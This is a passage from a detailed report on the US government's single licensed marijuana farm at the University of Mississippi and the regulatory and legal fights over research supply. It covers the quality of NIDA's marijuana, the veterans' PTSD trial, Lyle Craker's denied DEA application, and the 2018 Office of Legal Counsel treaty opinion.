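The CSA did not require the review either, but HHS could impose it because the government controlled the only supply. A psilocybin researcher with FDA clearance and a DEA registration could buy from any registered manufacturer willing to sell, while a marijuana researcher with the same clearance and registration also needed the committee's approval, a third review in addition to those by the FDA and HHS.

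The trial of smoked marijuana for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) shows how long this could take. *The Medical Marijuana Catch-22* (Campbell, 2015) cites sources reporting that the FDA cleared the trial in 2011 but the PHS committee did not approve it until March 2014. The committee may not have caused all of the delay, since the sponsor amended the protocol in October 2012. By July 2014 the university that employed Sue Sisley, the physician leading the study, had dismissed her, and three state universities later declined to host the trial.

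Campbell also cites a 2014 *Washington Post* report that many would-be marijuana researchers gave up once they learned how slow and expensive it was to get the drug. Nobody seems to have counted them, and doing so would be hard because an abandoned study usually leaves no public record.

In June 2015, HHS ended the PHS review for studies without federal funding, saying that it overlapped with the FDA's review in several important ways and was no longer necessary to support sound research. A privately funded researcher who wanted to give marijuana to patients then needed only FDA review and a DEA registration to order it from NIDA. The change shortened the wait, but the National Center was still the only grower.

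### How the marijuana compared with what people used

By May 2021, 36 states permitted medical marijuana and 17 permitted recreational use, but researchers still had only one legal supplier, Williams reported in *DEA Moves Toward Approving More Research Marijuana Growers*. State-licensed dispensaries sold a growing range of products, and scientists wanted to know whether the government's marijuana resembled those products.

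In *Compromised External Validity* (2017), Vergara, Bidwell and colleagues compared 98 cannabis samples listed on NIDA's website with 2,980 from Denver, Oakland, Sacramento and Seattle. Steep Hill, a commercial testing company that employed some of the researchers, had analyzed the city samples in 2013 and 2014. The team measured several of the plant's active compounds, including THC, which causes most of the intoxication, and CBD, which is not intoxicating.

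Among samples with at least 1 percent THC, NIDA's averaged 5.15 percent and Seattle's, the strongest, averaged 19.04 percent. NIDA's marijuana had 27 to 35 percent of the THC found in the state markets. It also had the lowest average CBD level, at 6.16 percent, compared with 12.83 percent in Sacramento.

The federal samples also contained 11 to 23 times as much cannabinol (CBN) as those from Oakland and Sacramento, the only other sources with figures to compare. CBN forms as THC breaks down and can be a sign of age. No sample from any source had more than 1 percent CBN, but the difference fits researchers' complaints about old samples. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Enforcement Administration Set to Increase Registered Marijuana Manufacturers for Research Purposes* (2021) lists those complaints along with others about mold, low potency and a narrow choice of products. NIDA replied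 that there was no universally accepted standard for mold on marijuana. According to its own certificates, it might store marijuana for up to 10 years before shipping it.

The 2017 comparison has weaknesses. Steep Hill and NIDA used different laboratory methods, so the researchers had to convert the results to a common form, and Steep Hill's customers were not a random sample of the market. But the researchers reached the same conclusion with two different conversion rates, and differences in equipment cannot easily explain a gap of about threefold.

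The evidence on variety is more mixed. Most NIDA samples had chemical profiles within the range found in Oakland and Sacramento, but they covered only part of it. Vergara and colleagues acknowledged that NIDA's list might offer more diversity than a single dispensary. They also found that, as of May 2016, NIDA's website offered researchers no concentrates or edibles, although people in Colorado alone were buying about 650,000 units of edibles a month.

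*Comparative Genetic Structure of Cannabis sativa* (Schwabe, Hansen et al., 2021) compared 49 samples at ten places in the genome. The two samples from NIDA differed from most dispensary marijuana and grouped with hemp in several analyses. The researchers did not claim that NIDA was supplying hemp. Durban Poison, a variety sold for its THC, also grouped with hemp, so a plant's ancestry does not by itself show how intoxicating it is.

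Vergara, Huscher and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic Evidence That Governmentally Produced Cannabis sativa Poorly Represents Genetic Variation*, sequenced DNA from the same two samples and compared them with 71 other genomes. The two samples were very similar to each other and distinct from the rest, but they had the most common types of chloroplast and mitochondrial DNA and a typical share of repeated DNA.

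These findings show that two batches of federal marijuana were genetically unusual. They are much weaker evidence about the farm as a whole, because NIDA offered 12 categories of marijuana and both studies relied on the same two samples. The 2021 paper's genetic data are therefore too limited to support its conclusion that NIDA's varieties lack diversity. The 2017 chemical comparison, which included 98 NIDA samples, is better evidence that researchers had a limited choice.

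### The trial of marijuana for veterans with PTSD

These limits affected the PTSD trial, which was sponsored by the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), a nonprofit that funds research on psychedelics and marijuana. Colorado's health department gave MAPS a $2.15 million grant for the trial. The researchers asked NIDA for marijuana with 12 percent THC and less than 1 percent CBD. According to Craker, NIDA said the closest it had was 10.6 percent THC. They also wanted a variety with 12 percent of each compound, and NIDA offered one with 8.9 percent THC and 9.3 percent CBD. Craker had reason to stress such cases because he was trying to persuade DEA that the supply was inadequate, but the published trial confirms that the balanced variety was weaker than the researchers had wanted.

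*The short-term impact of 3 smoked cannabis preparations versus placebo* (Bonn-Miller, Sisley and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a trial that randomly assigned 80 veterans to one of three kinds of marijuana or a placebo. The veterans could smoke as much as they wished, up to 1.8 grams a day, for three weeks. Clinicians scored their symptoms on a scale from 0 to 80 before and after. The average starting score was about 37.

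| Group | Strength reported by NIDA | Average fall in symptom score |
|---|---|---|
| High THC | about 12% THC, under 0.05% CBD | 15.2 |
| High CBD | 11% CBD, 0.5% THC | 8.4 |
| THC and CBD | about 7.9% THC, 8.1% CBD | 8.5 |
| Placebo | under 0.03% THC, under 0.01% CBD | 13.1 |

All four groups improved, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. In a second stage, 74 veterans each received an active preparation they had not yet tried. Those who took THC and CBD together improved more than the others, but this stage had no placebo group, so it cannot show that the marijuana caused the improvement.

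An independent laboratory tested the high-THC batch twice and found 9 percent THC, a quarter less than NIDA had reported. The other batches were close to their stated strength. In a trial meant to compare doses, an error of that size matters more than modest potency, because the researchers did not give the dose they had planned.

Weak marijuana is still a poor explanation for the lack of a clear benefit. Only about 19 people per group completed the first stage, so the trial could reliably detect only large differences between treatments, and the placebo group improved a great deal. Veterans in the high-THC group smoked an average of 14.6 grams out of a possible 37.8, so most of them could have taken more THC by smoking more. Everyone in that group also guessed that they had received an active drug, so the marijuana was evidently strong enough to notice and to undermine the trial's blinding.

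### What researchers could conclude

The trial tested marijuana with about 9 percent THC, so it can't show whether the much stronger products in dispensaries help or harm veterans. Much of the older research has the same limit, because nearly all American laboratory studies of marijuana in humans had used NIDA's supply, and until 2012 its varieties were far weaker than those in the 2017 comparison. If driving and memory get worse as THC rises, those studies may understate the harms of what people now smoke.

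American researchers who wanted to study stronger products had to give up some experimental control. The field experiment *Acute effects of high-potency cannabis flower and cannabis concentrates* had a sober comparison group but no placebo. DEA restrictions also prevented the researchers from checking how much THC the products contained, so they relied on product labels, which are not always accurate. The law does not explain all of these limitations, since participants in marijuana studies often realize when they have taken a placebo.

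Researchers in Canada had more freedom. *Potency-related effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance* (2026) describes a Toronto trial that tested marijuana with 6.25, 12.5 and 22 percent THC from a commercial grower, Aurora Cannabis. The middle dose was close to the strength that MAPS had struggled to obtain from NIDA. The Toronto researchers used NIDA's supply only for the placebo.

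NIDA's marijuana was also a problem for anyone hoping to turn the plant into an approved medicine. Craker argued that the FDA requires the last phase of trials to use the same product the company will sell, but NIDA had no authority to sell marijuana as a prescription drug. Researchers could use NIDA's supply for early studies, but a company with good results would need another source before the final trials. Bonn-Miller and colleagues likewise called for further studies with "cannabis suitable for FDA drug development".

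### The defense of the single farm

The National Center's supporters could argue that it gave scientists a standardized product. Noel Wilkin, the university's provost, said in 2023 that its researchers had provided "standardized, responsibly grown product" for more than 50 years. A scientist who runs a trial at several sites, or wants to repeat one, needs marijuana with the same known composition each time. Dispensaries choose products to please customers, so they have little reason to keep a variety unchanged for years. The mislabeled batch in the PTSD trial weakens the university's claim, but the other three of the four preparations matched their labels, and scientists completed many studies with the farm's marijuana.

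To meet demand for variety, NIDA also began offering marijuana with different balances of THC and CBD in 2012, and the 2015 contract covered extracts and the development of plants with specific chemical profiles. NIDA kept enough spare capacity for a sudden rise in orders, which a commercial grower might not have done for a market of a few research groups.

A single farm was also easy to monitor, because DEA had only one site to inspect and one set of records to check. None of the complaints that the Congressional Research Service collected in 2021 were about marijuana being diverted from the farm. Researchers might not have noticed a theft, but critics who wanted other growers would have had good reason to mention diversion if it had been a serious problem.

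Low cost was probably the most useful benefit to researchers. The 1999 guidance offered marijuana at cost to scientists without federal grants, and NIDA later supplied it free, so a small research group could spend its money on staff and patients. The government could afford this because the whole program cost only about $1.5 million a year.

That subsidy was in doubt in 2025. In July the university said that NIDA had not awarded it a task order for the year, according to Marijuana Moment's *Federal Agency Cancels Marijuana Production Deal With University Of Mississippi*. Maridose warned in *Cancellation of NIDA's free cannabis program at the University of Mississippi* (2025) that the change threatened clinical trials and that researchers would have to find other suppliers. As a rival grower, Maridose stood to gain if they did.

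NIDA said it had stopped placing new orders with the university after a government-wide review of costs, according to Filter's *NIDA Says It Halted Research-Cannabis Orders Due to DOGE Directive*. Some news reports said the university had lost its contract, but the contract remained in force until 2028, and NIDA still had marijuana in stock for approved studies. The university did not plan to seek a renewal, according to MJBizDaily's *Ole Miss loses federal contract to grow research-grade marijuana* (2025).

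By then DEA had registered at least 10 other growers, but the government had not signed a supply contract with any of them and had kept buying from the same farm. Once NIDA's stock runs out, researchers who relied on free marijuana will have to pay one of the new growers unless NIDA starts ordering again.

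## Lyle Craker's application for a second marijuana farm

On June 28, 2001, Lyle Craker, a professor of plant and soil science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied to DEA to register as a bulk manufacturer of marijuana. He wanted to give researchers an alternative to the Mississippi farm. He lost the case almost twelve years later. It depended largely on the first public interest factor, which concerns the number of manufacturers, and led DEA to publish its longest explanation yet of that factor.

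### From the application to the hearing

The idea for the application came from MAPS, the nonprofit that later sponsored the veterans' trial. Its president, Rick Doblin, wanted to sponsor a grower outside NIDA's program and chose Craker, according to DEA's final decision in the Federal Register (2009). MAPS agreed to pay for the equipment, the growing and the security. Researchers in its own studies would get the marijuana free, and others would get it free or for a donation. MAPS hoped to turn the plant into a prescription medicine, and Doblin testified that it needed a product it could test and, with FDA approval, sell.

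DEA wrote to Craker in March 2003 that NIDA's marijuana was acceptable and that NIDA could supply stronger varieties if approved studies needed them. Craker replied that researchers who praised the marijuana to DEA complained about it in private because they feared losing their only supply. That may have been true, but he had little proof. At the hearing, he could not recall who had told him, at the time he applied, that the quality was poor.

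In December 2004 DEA served Craker with an order to show cause. It proposed to deny his application, saying that registering him would be against the public interest and would breach the Single Convention. The agency added that his university could compete for NIDA's next contract. Craker asked for a hearing, and Mary Ellen Bittner, an administrative law judge, heard evidence on nine days in August and December 2005. Administrative law judges hear cases within the agency and recommend a result, but a senior official makes the final decision.

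### The judge's recommendation

Bittner recommended in February 2007 that DEA register Craker. Because DEA had been inconsistent about when supply and competition mattered, she evaluated his application both with and without those factors and found that he qualified either way.

She found minimal risk of diversion. Doblin would help decide who received the marijuana, but he would never hold it, and Craker would ship only to researchers with a DEA registration and the necessary approval from HHS.

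She found that NIDA's marijuana was generally good enough, despite some problems, but that the supply was inadequate because NIDA had refused marijuana to some researchers who held the necessary registrations and approvals. She also found competition inadequate, because some researchers with a legitimate need could not get marijuana. The government had pointed to the bidding for NIDA's contract, but she thought the bidding showed only that NIDA could meet its own needs.

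She thought the treaty did not bar the farm either, because research marijuana appeared to fall within its exceptions. This was the weakest part of her opinion. She relied partly on an exception for "special stocks", drugs that a government holds for its own special purposes, and Craker's lawyers conceded that she had cited the wrong term.

### DEA's refusal

Deputy Administrator Michele Leonhart rejected the recommendation in January 2009. She accepted that Craker would obey the law, had no drug convictions and would keep the marijuana secure. But she gave three grounds for refusal and called each sufficient on its own.

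Leonhart denied the application on three grounds. First, she read the Single Convention as requiring the government to control all wholesale trade in the raw plant, while Craker meant to supply researchers directly. She quoted Doblin's testimony that MAPS was trying to get the Public Health Service and NIDA "out of the picture". Second, she objected to Doblin's role, because he would have chosen the strains and allocated the crop, and he admitted that he smoked marijuana every week. Third, she found that Craker had not shown that the existing supply or competition was inadequate.

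This last ground led to the main legal dispute of the case, which was whether DEA could refuse an applicant because the market did not need another grower, even if it trusted him to handle the drug safely.

### Two readings of the first factor

The dispute turned on the instruction to control diversion "by limiting" the number of manufacturers. Craker's argument went roughly as follows:

1. The factor's purpose is to prevent diversion, and a limit on the number of manufacturers is a means to that end.
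2. If a new manufacturer would not make diversion harder to control, a limit that keeps it out does not serve the purpose.
3. Craker's farm would not make diversion harder to control.
4. DEA therefore had no reason under this factor to refuse him, even if researchers already had plenty of marijuana.

Leonhart's argument began from the same words:

1. Congress specified the means as well as the end, so DEA must consider the number of manufacturers in every case.
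2. A separate factor already covers the security of the applicant's own premises, so the first factor must concern the industry as a whole.
3. Each additional manufacturer tends to increase the risk of diversion.
4. DEA should therefore be reluctant to admit a newcomer unless the newcomer proves that supply or competition is inadequate without it.

The two sides mainly disagreed about whether DEA must find a risk in each case or may presume one whenever the number of manufacturers rises. Leonhart based the presumption on the 1969 Senate hearings. Senator Roman Hruska described an international policy of keeping the number of narcotics producers as low as possible, and Attorney General John Mitchell assured him that the Justice Department did not intend to expand their number "beyond necessity". Mitchell also explained that the bill mentioned competition to protect consumers from high prices.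 His answer supports a cap, but the bill's language on competition loosens it when buyers need more firms.

Her best argument was that Craker's reading gives those words almost no effect. If DEA must register every safe applicant, it never needs to ask whether supply or competition is adequate. DEA's own procedures also support her argument. When a firm applies to make a Schedule I or II drug in bulk, the agency notifies the existing manufacturers, who know much more about the market than about the applicant's security, and lets them object. It does not do this for less dangerous drugs.

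On Craker's reading, the first factor would still differ from the factor about the applicant's premises. Without considering prices or the number of competitors, DEA could ask whether adding a firm, even a careful one, would make the whole chain of distribution harder to police.

A DEA regulation also supports Craker's case. It provides that, to ensure adequate competition, DEA need not keep the number of manufacturers below what effective control allows merely because fewer firms could meet the demand. The natural reading is that DEA may register more firms until control begins to suffer. Leonhart called the regulation "somewhat awkwardly phrased" and applied it only where DEA had already found competition inadequate. She also acknowledged in a footnote that the Act does not clearly set an absolute ceiling on the number of manufacturers and only requires DEA to consider one. So even on her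 reading, this factor did not require her to refuse Craker.

### Opposite positions on opiate imports

Leonhart had to explain why DEA had recently argued for Craker's reading in cases about drug companies that wanted to import Schedule II drugs. DEA applies the same public interest factors to importers and bulk manufacturers. Most of the companies wanted to import narcotic raw materials, the opium poppy products used to make painkillers such as morphine.

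| Applicant | Drug | DEA's order | Did DEA weigh competition? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roxane | Cocaine hydrochloride | 1998 | Yes | Registered |
| Johnson Matthey | Narcotic raw materials | 2002 | No | Registered |
| Penick | Narcotic raw materials | 2003 | Yes | Registered |
| Chattem | Narcotic raw materials | 2006 | No | Registered |
| Craker | Marijuana | 2009 | Yes | Refused |

In the Roxane case, both sides hired economists, who argued over the prices the only existing importer had charged. DEA found competition inadequate and registered Roxane. Four years later, two existing importers opposed Johnson Matthey's registration with evidence that the market was already competitive, and DEA declared the evidence irrelevant. It relied on a rule it had proposed in 1974 and withdrawn the same year, after three manufacturers objected that the Act required DEA to consider competition.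 Eight months after the Johnson Matthey order, DEA did consider competition when it registered Penick, and found it inadequate even though the existing importers could meet the whole demand.

Noramco, one of those importers, challenged both registrations, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in *Noramco of Delaware, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2004). The court held that DEA could reasonably read the statute as it had for Johnson Matthey. DEA had taken a different approach in the Penick order, but the court did not treat that as a reason to overturn either decision.

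Chattem's application followed a similar course. When Chattem applied in 2001, Noramco and Mallinckrodt were the only registered importers of the raw materials, according to Justia's copy of the later court opinion. Both opposed the application, as did Penick, whose own registration Noramco was trying to block (D.C. Circuit, 2007). Leonhart registered Chattem in 2006 without considering competition. Penick then argued in court that DEA had ignored how another importer would affect diversion throughout the chain of distribution. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in *Penick Corp. v. DEA* in June 2007, four months after Bittner had recommended registering Craker.

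In 2009 Leonhart abandoned the reading she had used for Chattem three years earlier. She argued that an agency head may correct an interpretation she has come to think mistaken, and that the Johnson Matthey order was based on a withdrawn proposal and contained no analysis of the text. Her criticism of that order is convincing.

The pattern in the table is still awkward for DEA. All four companies got their registrations, whichever reading the agency used, and the change of reading in 2009 counted against the only applicant who wanted to grow marijuana outside NIDA's control. This does not prove bad faith. Drug companies that buy raw materials pay market prices, while researchers got marijuana free or at cost, so DEA could have applied the Penick approach honestly in both cases and reached different results.

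### How one supplier counted as adequate competition

Leonhart judged competition mainly by price. She relied on the Justice Department's written testimony on the bill, which said that the Attorney General could take notice when prices were "clearly and persistently excessive". DEA had also examined prices in the Roxane and Penick cases.

By that measure, researchers had no grounds for complaint, since none of them paid more than the marijuana cost to produce. Craker had no evidence that he could grow it more cheaply, and Doblin acknowledged that MAPS would have a profit motive. Leonhart added that every new producer increases competition a little, so if that were enough to justify registration, the cap in the statute would never exclude anyone.

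Price is a reasonable test of competition when sellers set prices and buyers can overpay, but a poor one when the government pays for the product. Public money kept NIDA's price low, and would have done so even if the farm had grown only one poor variety. No rival can undercut free marijuana, so nobody could show inadequate competition under this test while the subsidy lasted. Craker cared about quality, choice and who decided which studies went ahead, and price measures none of these. Leonhart considered the objection to federal control of distribution a matter of policy, outside the factor.

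Leonhart also relied on the bidding for NIDA's contract, writing that Craker should bid if he could grow better marijuana. Craker and Bittner had objected that the contract also required the winner to analyze marijuana seized by police, which a good grower might be unable to do. Leonhart answered that a bidder could hire a subcontractor for that work, which seems a fair reply.

Bidding can put some pressure on a sole supplier, because the supplier may lose the whole business at the next round. But Craker declined to bid because, if he had won, he would have been growing for NIDA, which would still have decided who got the crop. The competition that DEA offered could replace the farmer in Mississippi without giving researchers whom NIDA had refused another source.

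### A full vault and refused researchers

DEA had a very strong case that the existing supply was sufficient. In August 2005 the National Center held about 1,055 kilograms of marijuana for NIDA. It had harvested some of this as early as 1997 and had apparently grown nothing since 2001. The stock was more than ninety times the amount Craker proposed to grow, which was less than 12 kilograms. Seventeen studies sponsored by a California state research program had asked for marijuana since 1999, and all had received it.

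Craker did not dispute the size of the stock. He argued that the stock could not be adequate if legitimate researchers could not get any of it, and he pointed to three refusals.

In 1995, the physician Donald Abrams wanted to test marijuana on people with severe weight loss from HIV. NIDA objected to the study's design, partly because patients would take home two weeks' supply and nobody could control their doses. NIDA later asked him to study whether marijuana raised the amount of virus in people with HIV instead, and gave him marijuana and a $1 million grant.

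Ethan Russo, a neurologist, wanted to study marijuana for migraine. NIDA turned him down twice, in 1996 and 1997, and according to Doblin, Russo agreed that some of its criticisms were valid. His third protocol had private funding and approval from the FDA and an ethics board, but NIDA refused again in about 1999.

Chemic Laboratories asked for ten grams, less than a hundred-thousandth of the stock, to test a device that heats marijuana without burning it. It first applied in 2003. In July 2005 the Public Health Service committee rejected its revised protocol, saying that the study would add little to scientific knowledge and that a trial by Abrams was already testing the same device.

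Leonhart discounted the refusals of Abrams and Russo because Craker had not shown that either came after HHS changed its rules in May 1999. She found no evidence that HHS had since refused any clinical researcher with an FDA-approved protocol. She also did not count Chemic's study, which HHS had rejected, as part of the demand that the supply had to meet, because the Act allows DEA to register researchers only for "bona fide research" and leaves HHS to judge the merit of their protocols.

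That argument has some force, since a supply need not be large enough for every proposed study. But it also makes a finding of adequate supply nearly automatic. If HHS decides which studies count and NIDA supplies all the studies that HHS approves, the supply is adequate no matter how many researchers HHS turns away. Bittner avoided this problem by counting researchers whom NIDA had refused even though they had their other approvals. Her approach fits the word "legitimate" better, but Craker gave her few cases, and most of them were old.

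A much better example came in September 2011, a month after DEA had closed the case, when NIDA refused to sell marijuana for the FDA-approved trial for veterans with PTSD, according to MAPS's *U.S. First Circuit Court Upholds NIDA Monopoly on Marijuana for Research*. Leonhart had said the evidence lacked this kind of refusal. MAPS sponsored the trial and had an interest in the case, but other reports confirm the trial's long wait.

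At the hearing, Irwin Martin, an expert witness for Craker, testified that a drug developer who changes suppliers may have to repeat years of studies. The government's expert, David Auslander, thought that chemical tests might be enough to show that the old and new material were equivalent. Both experts agreed that a developer would be in serious trouble if the tests did not show this.

DEA had already allowed one private project of this kind, at the University of Mississippi. In 1999 it gave the National Center a separate registration to grow marijuana outside the NIDA contract, extract THC from it and develop a suppository. The university could supply drug companies with the extract but not the plant. Leonhart explained that the treaty's exception for preparations covered extracts but not the raw plant, which Craker wanted to distribute. The distinction is real, but it meant that the only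 grower could work with drug companies while an outsider with a similar aim could not start.

### Reconsideration and the appeal

Leonhart had based some findings on documents from outside the hearing, so she gave Craker 15 days to contest them. He did so in January 2009 and also asked her to reopen the hearing so he could call more witnesses. On February 13 he filed a petition in the First Circuit, in case the 30-day limit for appeals was already running, and the court agreed to wait for DEA.

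DEA took more than two years to decide. In December 2010 it refused to reopen the hearing but accepted further written arguments, and in August 2011 it refused to change the result. The agency denied that political or institutional bias had affected its decision. It conceded that some controls might address the concern about Doblin's marijuana use, but said the other grounds for denial were enough.

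The First Circuit ruled on April 15, 2013. The government had argued that the court could not hear the case because Craker had appealed too early and had not filed again after the 2011 order. The judges rejected this argument and then considered the first public interest factor.

They applied the doctrine that the Supreme Court set out in *Chevron* in 1984. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question at issue. If the statute was ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

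Craker and DEA each claimed that the statute clearly supported their reading, and the court disagreed with both. It noted that DEA had taken inconsistent positions. Craker argued that the D.C. Circuit had already rejected DEA's new reading in 2004, but that court had only held that the opposite reading was permissible. A statute may have more than one reasonable reading, so DEA could choose either. The agency had to explain the change, but the judges said this was "not a difficult standard to meet", and Leonhart's long analysis met it.

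The court also upheld her findings. The judges wrote that this was not an antitrust case and that nothing obliged DEA to treat a single manufacturer as inadequate competition. They said competition could be adequate without being as strong as possible. On supply, they declined to count every FDA-approved project as part of the demand. They added that Craker had not shown a shortage even by that measure, only that he disagreed with how HHS and NIDA chose projects.

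The judges deferred to DEA on almost every point. They held that its reading of the first factor was reasonable, without saying it was the better one. By the same reasoning, they could have upheld a decision to register Craker under the reading DEA had used for Chattem.

### The question after *Loper Bright*

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may not accept an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous. An agency's reading can still help persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it. DEA's reading has neither advantage, because the agency proposed the opposite rule in 1974 and changed course repeatedly between 1998 and 2009.

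A court with a case like Craker's would therefore have to decide for itself whether DEA may turn away a safe applicant because the market is well supplied. The most persuasive answer is probably between the two positions. The words about supply and competition must have some effect, so DEA should be able to consider the number of manufacturers. But Congress asked for a limit in order to control diversion, so DEA should have to explain how one more manufacturer would make diversion harder to control. It would have difficulty showing this for a small farm that grows under a quota and whose security it has approved.

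The court would also have to decide whose needs count as legitimate when DEA measures supply, and whether a low price and an open contract can amount to competition when there is only one seller. DEA would keep more discretion on these questions. Congress sometimes uses broad words to leave a judgment to an agency, and "adequate" may be one of them. *Loper Bright* also left in place courts' deference to agencies' findings of fact, so a judge would be unlikely to disturb the finding that NIDA had more than enough marijuana in storage.

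The Supreme Court said that rulings upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedents, so the government could cite the First Circuit's decision against a new applicant, and an applicant could cite the D.C. Circuit's approval of the opposite reading. But both courts held only that a reading was permissible, so a later court could reasonably conclude that neither settled what the statute's words mean.

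Even if Craker had won this argument, he could still have lost his case, because DEA had also denied his application under the Single Convention and the First Circuit did not rule on that ground.

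## The 2016 policy, the unpublished legal opinion and the Scottsdale lawsuits

On August 12, 2016, three years after Craker lost his appeal, the DEA announced that it wanted more marijuana growers. It now thought an independent farm could satisfy the Single Convention. Justice Department lawyers disagreed in an opinion that the department did not publish for almost two years, while every application waited.

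### A promise of more growers

The new policy appeared in DEA's *Applications To Become Registered Under the Controlled Substances Act To Manufacture Marijuana* (2016), a three-page statement in the Federal Register. DEA wrote that one grower had met a limited demand for most of the past fifty years, but that researchers now wanted a wider range of varieties and extracts, particularly ones with a set proportion of CBD. After talks with NIDA and the FDA, the agency had concluded that registering more growers was the best way to supply them. It also planned to let companies grow marijuana to develop commercial drugs, for which the NIDA contract had offered no clear legal route.

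On the same day, DEA refused a petition from Rhode Island and Washington to move marijuana out of Schedule I, because it found too little evidence of a medical use. More growers could help researchers produce that evidence, but DEA suggested in a footnote that money might matter more than supply. It cited California, which had set aside $9 million for marijuana research in 1999. The research appeared to stop when the funding did. The example is fair, but at about the same time Ethan Russo's migraine study had private funding and still got no marijuana.

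When Leonhart refused Craker in 2009, she read the treaty as prohibiting a farm from supplying researchers directly. The 2016 policy let a farm supply them if it agreed in writing to ship marijuana only with DEA's prior approval, and only to registered researchers whose protocols HHS had found scientifically sound. DEA argued that this fitted the treaty's purposes because private parties would trade only under federal supervision. But the policy still left the trade in private hands, and DEA itself quoted the official United Nations commentary on the treaty, which explains that the wholesale trade "cannot be entrusted to private traders" because licensed traders had let large quantities leak.

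DEA kept its power to limit the number of growers and would ask whether each new applicant was necessary for an adequate supply, much as Leonhart had done. It also warned that past illegal dealings in marijuana could weigh heavily against an applicant, even if state law had allowed them. This conflicted with the plan to offer researchers more variety, because the growers who knew most about the strong marijuana sold in dispensaries had been breaking federal law.

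The statement bound nobody and set no date for decisions.

### Three years without a decision

By August 2019 DEA had received 33 applications, 26 of them by the end of 2017, according to its *Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Applications* (2019). It had neither approved nor refused any of them. The applicants included the University of California, Davis, the Battelle Memorial Institute, the Confederated Tribes of the Colville in Washington State, many small cannabis companies and even the University of Mississippi, which applied for a registration to make marijuana extract.

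One applicant was the Scottsdale Research Institute, the Arizona company through which Sue Sisley, the physician who led the veterans' trial, does her research. Its *Amended Petition for a Writ of Mandamus* (2019) compares the three-year wait with DEA's usual pace. In a 2016 presentation, DEA estimated that processing an application took up to four to six months. Siemens Healthcare Diagnostics applied in December 2018 to make a Schedule II substance, and DEA published notice of the application about three months later. Insys, which wanted to make synthetic versions of marijuana's compounds, got its notice within seven months. Scottsdale picked these examples to help its case, but the difference is still large.

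Sisley had applied in October 2016. Weeks later, in a questionnaire response, she told DEA that she needed her own crop to develop a prescription drug. Each time she asked about progress, she learned there was none. Members of Congress from both parties also wrote to the Attorney General and DEA, beginning with Senators Orrin Hatch and Kamala Harris in April 2018. Scottsdale knew of no reply to any of the letters.

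### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

The applicants did not know that OLC was reviewing the whole licensing system. On June 6, 2018, it sent its conclusions to DEA's acting chief counsel. Henry Whitaker, who signed the opinion for the Department of Justice, found that neither the 2016 policy nor the existing Mississippi arrangement complied with the Single Convention. His argument went roughly as follows:

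1. DEA may not register a grower on terms that breach the treaty.
2. Article 23 gives the government five tasks, which run from designating the land to taking physical possession of the harvest and monopolizing the wholesale trade.
3. One agency must carry out all five tasks unless the country's constitution prevents it, and the US Constitution does not.
4. DEA and NIDA divided the tasks between them.
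5. Neither agency took physical possession of the crop or ran the wholesale trade, because the National Center stored the marijuana and shipped it to researchers itself.
6. The 2016 policy would also have let growers keep and ship their own crops, so it failed for the same reasons.

DEA had already conceded in 2011 that the United States did not strictly follow the single-agency rule. The State Department suggested that NIDA could be acting on DEA's behalf, but Whitaker knew of no statute that let DEA supervise NIDA.

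Much of the opinion concerns the words "physical possession", which the treaty does not define. Whitaker noted that growers must "deliver" their total crops to the agency, which suggests that the marijuana has to change hands. The UN commentary recommends setting a date after which a private grower who still holds the harvest is breaking the law. American courts distinguish physical possession, or direct control of a thing, from constructive possession, or the power to obtain control of it. NIDA specified storage temperatures in its contract and checked the university's work mainly from an office in Maryland. In Whitaker's view, this gave NIDA constructive possession at most.

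He then considered whether the university's employees could hold the crop for the government. In 1976 the Supreme Court had said that a contractor's staff become federal agents only if the government can control the details of their daily work. NIDA did not supervise the National Center that closely, and under the contract the university worked "not as an agent of the Government". The National Center was not part of the government either, since it belonged to the university, occupied a university building and did other research.

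Whitaker interpreted the wholesale monopoly just as strictly. He reasoned that the treaty requires the agency to own the crop and be its only distributor, so regulating the trade by approving other people's shipments was not enough. The exception for medicinal cannabis did not apply, because federal law recognized no accepted medical use.

### Objections to OLC's reading

Article 39 of the treaty lets a country adopt controls "more strict or severe" than the required ones. The State Department's legal adviser had told OLC that the NIDA contract might qualify because it guarded against diversion during cultivation as well as after harvest. Whitaker replied that a substitute must be clearly stricter. The UN commentary's examples are banning a drug instead of licensing it and imposing the death penalty instead of prison. In Whitaker's view, good security on the farm did not make up for leaving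 the trade in private hands, where the drafters had seen the greater danger.

The State Department also pointed to Australia, Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom, whose governments let private growers distribute marijuana without taking the crop. Whitaker gave little weight to the practice of a handful of the treaty's 186 parties and cited counterexamples. Czech growers must sell their harvest to a state institute within four months, and Italy's only authorized grower appeared to be its army. India and Turkey buy the opium crop, and Peru buys coca leaves, under the same article.

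The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the treaty, had never objected to the American system. Whitaker gave this little weight because the board's job is to identify serious threats to the treaty's aims, and it had described the same requirements in its 2014 report. He had better evidence in the drafting history. An early draft would have let a "licensed scientific institute" produce small amounts of cannabis for research under close state supervision, much as the University of Mississippi did, but the drafters dropped that provision.

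In *Using One Dying Regime to Save Another* (2020), the law professor Robert Mikos called the opinion's reading of the treaty highly debatable and suggested that the Trump administration may have used the treaty as an excuse. Jeff Sessions, then Attorney General, had called marijuana "only slightly less awful" than heroin and had struggled to persuade Congress to fight the drug harder. By citing a treaty that Congress had already written into the CSA, he could stop the 2016 policy without a vote. Mikos added that arguably every administration since Nixon's had interpreted the treaty more flexibly, and that even the Trump administration's State Department disagreed with OLC.

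OLC has the better argument on the treaty's text, because Mikos offers no other meaning for "physical possession" and relies instead on the treaty's purposes and on what governments have done. His suspicion about OLC's motive is harder to judge, but if OLC had only wanted to keep newcomers out, it would have had no obvious reason to condemn the Mississippi farm as well.

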